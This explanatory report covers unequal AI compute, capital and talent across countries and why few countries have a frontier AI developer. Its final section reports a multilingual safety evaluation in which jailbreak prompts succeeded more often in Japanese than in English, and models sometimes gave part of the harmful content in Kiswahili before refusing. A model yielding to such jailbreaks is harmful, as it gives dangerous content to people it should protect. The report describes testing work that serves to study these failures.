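# Unequal AI resources between countries, and how sharing knowledge, compute and data could widen participation in AI safety research

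## How unequally are AI resources spread between countries?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as the models behind ChatGPT depend on specialised computer chips, large collections of data, electricity, money and skilled people. Countries have very unequal amounts of these resources. A few companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time). Most of the world's AI computing power is also in those two countries, and many countries have almost none. This inequality affects AI safety research, the study of how AI systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it, because researchers who test and examine these models need many of the same resources as the companies that build them.

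### What a model consumes

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. During training, the model predicts what comes next in text, images and computer code, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that leading models have been trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in runs of more than 100 days. Developers then train the model further, often by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed.

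Training, running and studying AI models takes compute, which is computing power, mostly from specialised chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the usual unit for pricing and allocating them is the GPU-hour, one chip for one hour. The largest known cluster in March 2025 was Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate that it had 200,000 chips, used $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. Running the whole cluster for one day uses 4.8 million GPU-hours.

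Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per answer than training takes in total, and older or weaker chips can often do it. But the computing has to be repeated for every question, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that over a billion people now use conversational AI each week. A model's owner also decides how much of it outsiders can see. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs, usually through a paid interface, while white-box access also lets them inspect the model's parameters and internal activity. If the owner publishes the parameters for download, anyone with enough hardware can run, study and modify the model, which is then called open-weight.

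The next step is evaluation, a systematic test of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are fixed lists of questions. Others put the model to work in a simulated setting, such as a mock cyberattack, and cost much more to build. Both kinds require people to write the tasks, run the model many times and judge the answers in its users' language. Judging the answers is hard because people speak more than 7,000 languages and, according to the United Nations panel, AI developers and testers cover only a small fraction of them.

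Evaluation is one of the main kinds of AI safety research. Another is interpretability, the study of model internals. A researcher might, for example, train a small program on a model's internal activity to detect whether the model is being honest, which requires more than black-box access. Work on safer training methods changes how a model learns, for example so that it refuses dangerous requests or follows its instructions more reliably. This work can use a lot of compute because each experiment involves training or retraining something. Research on rules and institutions covers who should test models, what companies should have to disclose and who is responsible for a failure. It needs few chips, but it needs people who understand the technology and can obtain the facts.

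### Counting chips and counting models

According to the United Nations panel's report of July 2026, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, public and private, was in the United States in 2025, with 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world.

The panel took those shares from Pilz and colleagues, who searched company announcements, an existing list of supercomputers and records of known AI models. They looked for every system that had, when it started up, at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They found about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus some older ones, so "the 500 largest" includes only large systems with some public record. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they believe the overall distribution is broadly right.

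The sample covers at most a fifth of the total, so it could be badly wrong, and outsiders can't check the rest. The American lead is so wide that even a large error would not erase it. China's exact share is less certain. Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their machines, although Pilz and colleagues judged that this had not hurt their coverage.

The shares are also old for this field. Stanford HAI found that world AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If that pace held, capacity grew nearly fivefold between the March 2025 count and the panel's publication of it. Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the database, gives the same American and Chinese shares for May 2025. A newer figure divides compute by whose models used it, not by where the chips were. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, by the commentator Dror Poleg, adds up the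 estimated training compute of the models in another Epoch AI database. In its August 2026 update, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of that compute.

The United Nations panel also reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 "notable" AI models in 2025, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. These numbers come from the AI Index, which relies on Epoch AI. Epoch AI's staff pick notable models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation, so a modest model that works well in Swahili would seldom qualify. A model whose authors work in two countries can count for both. The totals also change as Epoch AI adds entries, though the ratio of American to Chinese models has stayed almost the same. Stanford HAI first published counts of 50 American and 30 Chinese models, from a snapshot of 12 February 2026, and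 its web page for the same chapter now has 59 and 35.

The first printing is still useful for its figures on other countries. South Korea had five notable models, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Three companies (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) made 42 of the year's 95 notable models, which suggests that the country totals depend heavily on a few companies.

### Compute North, Compute South, Compute Desert

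*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map which countries have AI chips that people can pay to use. A researcher in Lima or Nairobi cannot learn from world shares whether her own country has any. The map is based on cloud regions, each a group of linked data centres in one area. A cloud company's customers choose the region where their work will run.

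In October 2023 the three researchers went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They listed 187 regions in 39 countries and noted which of five Nvidia chips each region offered. Thirty of the countries had a region that offered at least one of the chips.

The type of chip then determined each country's category. Compute North countries host chips suited to developing models, which in 2023 meant Nvidia's A100 from 2020 or H100 from 2023. Compute South countries host only chips better suited to running existing models, in practice the V100 from 2017. Compute Desert countries host no public cloud AI compute. The researchers' table lists 17 countries and territories in the North and 13 in the South. All the others were Deserts, and most of those had no cloud region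 of any kind.

| Country or territory | Cloud regions | With AI chips | With H100 | With A100 | With V100 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 | North |
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 | North |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | North |
| India | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | North |
| Brazil | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | South |
| Switzerland | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | South |
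| Taiwan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | South |
| Norway | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Desert |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Desert |

The labels are based on a country's best chip and ignore how many chips it has, so India, with a single A100 region, is in the same class as the United States. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States did, but none with the H100, which American export controls kept out of China. Cloud companies treat the number of chips per region as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could give a figure. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably hold more chips of any given type, so the true gap is likely wider than the map shows. The census also left out chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's.

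The same team repeated the exercise in 2025 and added three European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions they found had AI chips, and that these were spread over 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips fit for training, and nine could only run models. A New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald gives the more widely quoted figure of 32 countries, about 16% of the world's nations, but the difference doesn't affect the overall picture. The United States had 26 of the AI regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

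Comparing 2023 with 2025 is risky. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a V100 region in 2023 but had dropped out of the census by 2025, which may reflect an ageing chip or a change in what the researchers counted as much as any loss of hardware. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, now runs an automated version of the census. It sorts chips into four tiers, according to whether they can train a model, only fine-tune one (train it a little further for a particular use), only run one, or do none of these. The V100 is in the fine-tuning tier. The OECD version covers more kinds of chip than the 2023 census, including Google's, but still doesn't count how many chips there are.

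### Borrowed chips and foreign landlords

People in a Compute Desert can still rent chips abroad, because cloud computing is easily traded across borders. A census of compute locations does not count this trade. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, gives the United States an estimated 87% share of the world's cloud computing exports.

Renting computing power has not closed the gap, because it takes money. High-income countries bought about 84% of American cloud exports in 2023. Lower-middle-income countries bought 2%, and low-income countries' share rounded to zero. Amazon charged $98 an hour for a virtual machine with Nvidia's H100, compared with less than half a cent for its cheapest ordinary machine.

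The Oxford maps also omit government supercomputers and clusters that companies keep for themselves, such as those Meta used to train its early Llama models. Pilz and colleagues include the ones they could find of both kinds, and the shares they report are, if anything, more unequal. A full count seems unlikely to show the countries with the least compute having a larger share.

A country does not necessarily own the AI chips on its soil. American companies operate 87 AI cloud hubs, according to the 2025 census reported in The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only 26 hubs of any ownership are in the United States, so at least 61 of the American ones must be abroad. According to iAfrica, South Africa has four hubs, as many as South Korea or Australia, but foreign companies own all four. Location still matters because a government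 can enforce its rules more easily on a data centre inside its borders, which is a large part of why Lehdonvirta and colleagues mapped the hubs. But only the United States, China and a handful of European states both host the data centres and have a domestic company running them, according to the census data that ITPro describes.

### Gaps among rich countries, and within the Global South

The 2023 data do not fit a split between rich and poor countries very well. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, only 13 OECD members hosted cloud compute fit for training models, four more could only run them, and the rest had no public cloud AI compute. Belgium, Finland, Norway, Poland and Spain all had cloud regions without any AI chips. Switzerland and Taiwan were in the same class as Peru, although one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

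Countries with a lot of one AI resource do not always have much of the others. A country can be rich and strong in science but have very little of the particular hardware that frontier models need. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants on Stanford HAI's measure. Germany has 41 of the 500 machines on the TOP500, a list of conventional supercomputers submitted voluntarily by their owners, but Epoch AI describes Germany, Japan and France as having a marginal role in AI clusters.

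The Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, is not uniform either. The World Bank still classes China as middle-income, and any total for the Global South depends heavily on whether China is included. Without China, low- and middle-income countries have 65% of the world's people and 19% of its economic output. They have 16% of the capacity in co-location data centres, where companies rent space for their servers, but 1% of the computing capacity on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Both capacity figures cover general-purpose computing, so they are only a rough guide to AI resources.

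Countries within that group differ enormously. Brazil has nine machines on the TOP500 list and India has six. The World Bank counts both among the countries with a decent stock of servers and data centres, along with Malaysia, South Africa and others. Low-income countries have 9% of the world's people but less than 0.1% of its co-location capacity, and no machine on the TOP500. A safety researcher in São Paulo may find that the nearest suitable chips are expensive and foreign-owned, while a researcher in a low-income country may find none to rent within its borders. Low-income countries also often lack the reliable electricity needed to run such chips.

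New data centers will change these numbers, though perhaps not for the countries with the fewest AI resources. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest projects planned outside the United States in Epoch AI's cluster database include a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, a 3-gigawatt site in South Korea, and 1-gigawatt sites in France and in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their dates and sizes are rough, and projects this large are often delayed. If they are finished, India and several already wealthy countries will rank higher in the next census, and low-income countries will rank about the same.

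## Why do so few countries have a frontier AI developer?

A country can host large data centres and still have no company that builds frontier models. Besides chips and electricity, a frontier developer needs experienced researchers, investors who will cover years of losses, and customers whose payments help fund the next model. Many rich countries have some of these, but few have ever had all of them in one company.

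### The price of one training run

Training consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and developers measure the size of a run by counting them. A run of 10²⁶ operations makes a good example because California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, sets its threshold there.

Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each one delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then

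10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for one chip,

or about 69 million GPU-hours. Some 29,000 chips would finish the job in 100 days. At $2 per GPU-hour it would cost about $140 million.

Until recently, two dollars an hour was a fair price to rent an H100. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed a range of $1.50 to $3. But in mid-October customers were paying $2.74, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but in 2026 the H100's rent rose 35% from its January level and the newer H200's rose 160%, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

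The assumption about useful work is also a little generous. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15–35% of their theoretical peak during the main stage of training, and less when the model learns by attempting tasks. Their figures are for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, but 25% is a reasonable pessimistic case.

| Chip and assumption | GPU-hours | Price per hour | Cost of the run |
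|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 40% of peak, old price | 69 million | $2.00 | $139 million |
| H100 at 40% of peak, price paid in October 2026 | 69 million | $2.74 | $190 million |
| H100 at 40% of peak, advertised price | 69 million | $3.53 | $245 million |
| H100 at 25% of peak, price paid in October 2026 | 112 million | $2.74 | $308 million |
| B200, 2.5 times as fast as an H100 | 28 million | $9.52 | $264 million |

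The last row uses a late-November price from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Newer chips save time, but at these rental prices they don't make the run cheaper.

UNESCO's statistics from around 2020 imply that Paraguay and El Salvador each spent roughly $40–60 million a year on all research, public and private, so a single $190 million training run would cost as much as three to five years of that research. India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has about $1.2 billion over five years, and one run would take most of a year's budget. In Switzerland, a run would take about a fifth of the roughly $1 billion that the Swiss National Science Foundation awards each year across all fields. Losing that money would be painful for Swiss scientists, but the Swiss government could easily afford a run. The price of a single run can therefore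 explain why Paraguay has no frontier developer, but not why Switzerland, Norway and Japan have none.

### Experiments, staff and failed attempts

Developers spend much more on the work leading up to a model's final training run than on the run itself. They test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, or about $500 million of $5 billion. Their figures for two Chinese companies, based on documents that both published before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, are 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

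If those shares hold elsewhere, a developer whose final run costs $190 million should expect to spend between $0.8 billion and $2 billion on research compute in total. That range is based on only three companies, and the error bars on each are wide. The shares also measure money, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the split in actual operations is probably more even. Still, all three companies, which differ greatly in size and span two countries, spent most of their research compute on something other than the finished model.

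Staff are another major cost. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By Epoch AI's breakdown, Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, far more than its $27 million of revenue but much less than the $183 million it spent on research compute.

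Companies can pay all this and still fail. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the industry in mid-2026, counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions a leading model now takes, and judges that three of them have little to show for it. Meta, the clearest case, has money, chips and a large research staff, and the essay blames its poor results on dysfunction and changes of leadership. SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, built data centres very quickly and now rents part of them to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI reports. A government that bought the same hardware could easily end up renting it out too.

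### Chips, and who can make them

No country has the whole supply chain for AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to make chips that Nvidia and others design in the United States. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

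China has tried harder than any other country to build its own supply chain, because American export controls restrict what it can buy. ASML does not ship EUV machines there, so SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, has to use older equipment. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that only about 26% of SMIC's most advanced chips are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC. High-bandwidth memory is even scarcer. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory supply to improve considerably by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold by then.

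Software adds to the problem because developers have spent years writing and debugging programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. The Chinese alternatives have more bugs and worse documentation, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

Most countries will never try to make AI chips and don't need to, since they can buy or rent them within the limits of American export rules. Their difficulty is keeping up with the industry's growth. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, if a ministry buys a cluster and then nothing more for two years, the industry's quarterly purchases will have grown about sixfold.

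Hosting an essential supplier has not been enough either. Every frontier developer depends on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, but neither place has a frontier developer.

### Capital and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

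Companies at this stage lose money, so they need backers who will fund them for years. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion and its revenue about $4.5 billion. Z.ai's expenses in the first half of that year were more than eleven times its revenue. American investors have been much more willing to cover such losses than investors anywhere else. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though Chinese state funds make the real difference smaller. It also puts infrastructure spending in 2026 at about $764 billion for five American cloud companies and about $102 billion for four large Chinese companies.

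DeepMind, a London start-up with some of the best AI researchers in the world, was Britain's best candidate for a frontier AI developer until it sold itself to Google, a richer American company, in 2014. Its researchers stayed in London and still help build frontier models, but Google owns the models and runs them on its own chips.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a large data centre. Running a one-gigawatt site for a year, power included, costs about a fortieth as much as building it. But developers need a large, steady supply in one place, and soon, which the United States may struggle to provide. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short by 2028. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, so it would be ahead if electricity were the main constraint. Heffernan roughly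 estimates that all the AI chips Huawei has made since 2025 could use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. Unreliable grids are a real constraint for low-income countries, but the cost of chips would limit them first.

### Researchers and paying customers

Researchers go where the chips, salaries and other researchers are. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how poorer countries start losing researchers at university. Many universities in these countries have added AI courses but lack the computers and specialised teachers to run them well. Their best students therefore go abroad to study, and foreign companies offer them pay that nobody at home can match. This leaves their home countries with fewer people who could teach the next students or start a company.

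Okolo and Raji cite an estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. The figure dates from 2023 and covers researchers from rich countries as well as poor ones, so it is little guide to how many a country like Nigeria loses. It also doesn't show whether emigration is a cause or a result of a country's lack of a serious laboratory. Emigration is probably both. Talent is not enough by itself, since Switzerland and Singapore have plenty of it for their size but no frontier developer of their own.

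A better model also attracts more paying customers, and the developer can use their money to rent more chips for the next model. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, which leaves them far less to reinvest. Customers also show a developer where its model fails, though outsiders can't easily judge how much that helps.

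A newer kind of feedback, in which AI models help build better ones, may turn out to be stronger than either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks with clear instructions. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that Anthropic's own AI was responsible for much of the speedup. METR's staff disagreed about parts of this, and Anthropic redacted some of the numbers. If the guess is right, the companies with the best models get the most help in building better ones, while newcomers have to make do with whatever those companies choose to sell.

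### Do better methods let newcomers in?

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic released rare information about how much computing its models had needed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published data on how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that get more capability from the same number of operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some of the models used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He also thinks that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*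 (2026), a Chinese news report.

For example, three older Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text but scored differently on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities (130, 133 and 140) because of the later stage of training. backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the total under 10²⁶ includes the compute used in that stage. Another participant pointed out that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have used more.

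Renting the chips to train a frontier model may cost less than $200 million, but the final training run is not the main obstacle to entry. Ten runs of 10²⁶ operations each would cost about $2 billion at October's rents, while Anthropic's compute bill for a single quarter was nearly $10 billion. A large part of the rest pays for answering customers' questions, and much of it pays for the experiments that produce efficient training methods. A newcomer with $200 million could rent the chips for the final run but would not know how to train a frontier model on them. The low price therefore doesn't support the forum post's claim that dangerous models could soon spread beyond anyone's control.

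*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. The least promising option is to invent better methods faster than the leaders, because testing ideas takes compute and some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, pay off more in larger training runs. Copying the leaders' methods works better. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one.

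The third option is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This can reduce the compute needed several-fold, and only about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller ones. But smaller copies lose more of that ability. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 answered 71.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for a distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% for one with 1.5 billion. Leading companies have also started to defend against distillation. Anthropic says its countermeasures have cut the data distillers can collect by 90–99%, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, though customers can still see every step a model takes when it writes code on their own machines.

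Epoch AI concludes that these methods probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute, though it says the evidence is patchy. The spending figures fit that view only loosely. A company that copies should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax does spend a larger share, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share also falls to about 12%.

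Better methods have greatly reduced the cost of matching what the leading developers could do a year ago, and that cost keeps falling. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, less than a single training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at current rental prices, and this was enough to make it one of the world's better-known developers. Matching what the leaders can do now depends more on experiments and on people who know which ones to run, and increasingly on already having a frontier model.

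### The partial exceptions

China comes closest to matching the United States. It has a huge home market, many excellent researchers, abundant electricity, and large technology companies that can fund AI with profits from their other businesses. Its developers also publish many of their models with open weights, which attracts users abroad. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in a ChinaTalk article. The article puts the full gap at perhaps two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

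Seven months is a small lag for a country with so much less computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about sixteen times as much AI compute. It calculates that this should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation recovers roughly half of that lead. ChinaTalk suspects that following the leaders helps in other ways too, such as by letting Chinese companies buy older training data at a discount. If so, China owes its position partly to the American companies it competes with. It also depends on American hardware. According to IFP figures in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, China will have access to the equivalent of 8.8 million H100 chips in 2027, up from 4.6 million, and American companies will have designed about 65% of that capacity. Some of it will be in foreign data centres,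 which Chinese companies use over the internet.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what China can do with its own chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power capacity from the size and number of cooling units in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips it probably contains. They estimate that it has about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They know of only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. The largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

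Still, 81,000 H100-equivalents is plenty for the training run worked out above. If Huawei's chips were used as fully as the example assumes, Horinger could finish 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days, or in 80 days at the bottom of the range. Worse software would make the run take longer, perhaps a lot longer. Even so, China can evidently train models of this size on its own chips, but it doesn't have enough chips to also run hundreds of experiments and serve a billion users.

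France had AI researchers who returned from abroad or never had to leave. Google and Meta both ran AI laboratories in Paris, and in 2023 three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI there. Mistral could hire from French universities with a strong mathematical tradition, draw on nuclear electricity, and find European backers who wanted an alternative to American suppliers. ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025, but that is about what Anthropic spends on compute in two weeks.

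The United Arab Emirates had money and a government that acted early. In 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, then the largest open-weight language model. The institute trained it on about 4,000 chips rented from Amazon, using around 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-fifth of the run in the example. None of the institute's later releases has been as prominent. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi would end any shortage of chips in the country, but foreign companies may well be its main users.

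South Korea has a broader base for AI development than any other country on this list except China. It has two of the three big memory chip makers, the search and cloud company Naver, and industrial groups like LG and SK that can pay for research. In August 2025 the government picked five teams to build national models and supplied some of them with chips. It asked the teams to reach 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models.

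India has very many software engineers and a government willing to subsidise chips for them. The IndiaAI Mission gave Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months. Running continuously and as efficiently as in the example, those chips would do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. Sarvam released models with up to 105 billion parameters in early 2026 and put much of its effort into Indian languages, where it faced less competition from the leading companies.

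The lag of France, the Emirates, South Korea and India is harder to estimate than China's. In October 2026 the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models from the four countries should therefore be further behind than that, at least in cybersecurity. This lower limit does not apply to the closed models that Mistral also sells. A lag of a year or more seems likely for all four countries, given how little compute they have had, but this is a guess.

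### Cost, talent, policy or choice

For most countries, including Paraguay, cost is enough to explain the lack of a frontier AI developer, without considering policy or strategy. A state that spends $50 million a year on all its research cannot pay for one frontier training run, let alone the experiments, and the lack of money will also lead talented people to leave.

People disagree about why many rich countries have no frontier developer. The American companies took the lead long before the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, though people often blame European regulation for the gap. Japan and Singapore regulate AI lightly and have no frontier developer either. Policy has mattered more through its effect on the supply of resources. Export controls have held China back, and public money got the Emirati, South Korean and Indian projects started, though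 it has not yet produced a frontier developer in any country.

The effects of talent and capital are hard to separate because each attracts the other. DeepMind's case suggests that capital was scarcer than talent in Britain. Meta's case shows that a company can have a great deal of both and still fall behind, so a government cannot count on getting a national developer simply by funding one.

It remains possible that most rich countries compared the costs and decided to buy AI rather than develop it. That would be sensible, because a government can download a Chinese open-weight model for free for uses that can tolerate a lag of about half a year, and it can rent the best American models by the token. Developing its own would mean spending billions on a company that would probably lose money and come fifth. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, worth around $2 trillion, could have paid for a frontier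 developer several times over, but it owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft instead. It is impossible to tell from the outcome whether Norway chose this or lacked the researchers and founders to do otherwise, and the same is true of Switzerland and Japan. The choice also gets harder to reverse each year, as the leaders' revenue grows and their models do more of the research.

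## What does AI safety research miss when few countries do it?

A safety test can find only the harms its writers thought to test for. These writers mostly work in the countries that build the models, and they mostly write in English. Supporters of wider participation argue that the tests therefore miss risks in other countries. They could be wrong if models fail in much the same ways everywhere, or if developers find the failures elsewhere on their own.

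Every AI safety benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, starts from a list of harms, and searching that list more thoroughly will not reveal a harm that is missing from it. This limit still applies when developers use AI models to search other models for weaknesses, as they increasingly do. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026), an independent researcher in Bengaluru, accepts that these automated attackers find more failures on standard benchmarks than people do, faster and at lower cost. That result seems to count against wider participation, but it covers only the harms already listed.

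He offers two precedents. For about twenty years, academic cryptographers judged a system by its mathematics. Then in 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. In the second case, manufacturers of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal.

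The oximeter case supports the argument less than it seems to, because researchers had already documented the error in 2005 and the people who could change the devices did not act. Both precedents also show only that narrow testing can miss problems, not how much AI testing misses.

### Two models in ten languages

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, links government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. By February 2025, teams from eight countries and the European Union had finished a joint Network exercise. The teams wanted to know whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science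 and Resources.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the teams tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili (Swahili). They started with about 700 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its rules. They translated these to produce more than 6,000 prompts, often by machine first, and native speakers checked the results. A third AI model, the judge, labelled each response as acceptable or not. Human annotators from the institutes did the same, and their label counted when the two disagreed.

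The models performed somewhat worse in the other languages than in English, but results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English results. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model is which. Performance lagged not only in low-resource languages, which have little machine-readable text or speech for training and testing AI, but also in Mandarin and Japanese.

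The gap was much wider for jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably only about half the time. When the Japanese team ran the jailbreaking prompts itself, the prompts worked on one model 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English. They worked on the other model 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category, so a Kiswahili speaker's safety could depend more on the choice of model than on the language. The Kenyan annotators found answers that mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question. Sometimes a model refused clearly in English but gave part of the harmful content in Kiswahili before refusing. Some "acceptable" answers were safe only because the model had misunderstood the request, so models may answer such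 requests less safely as their Kiswahili improves.

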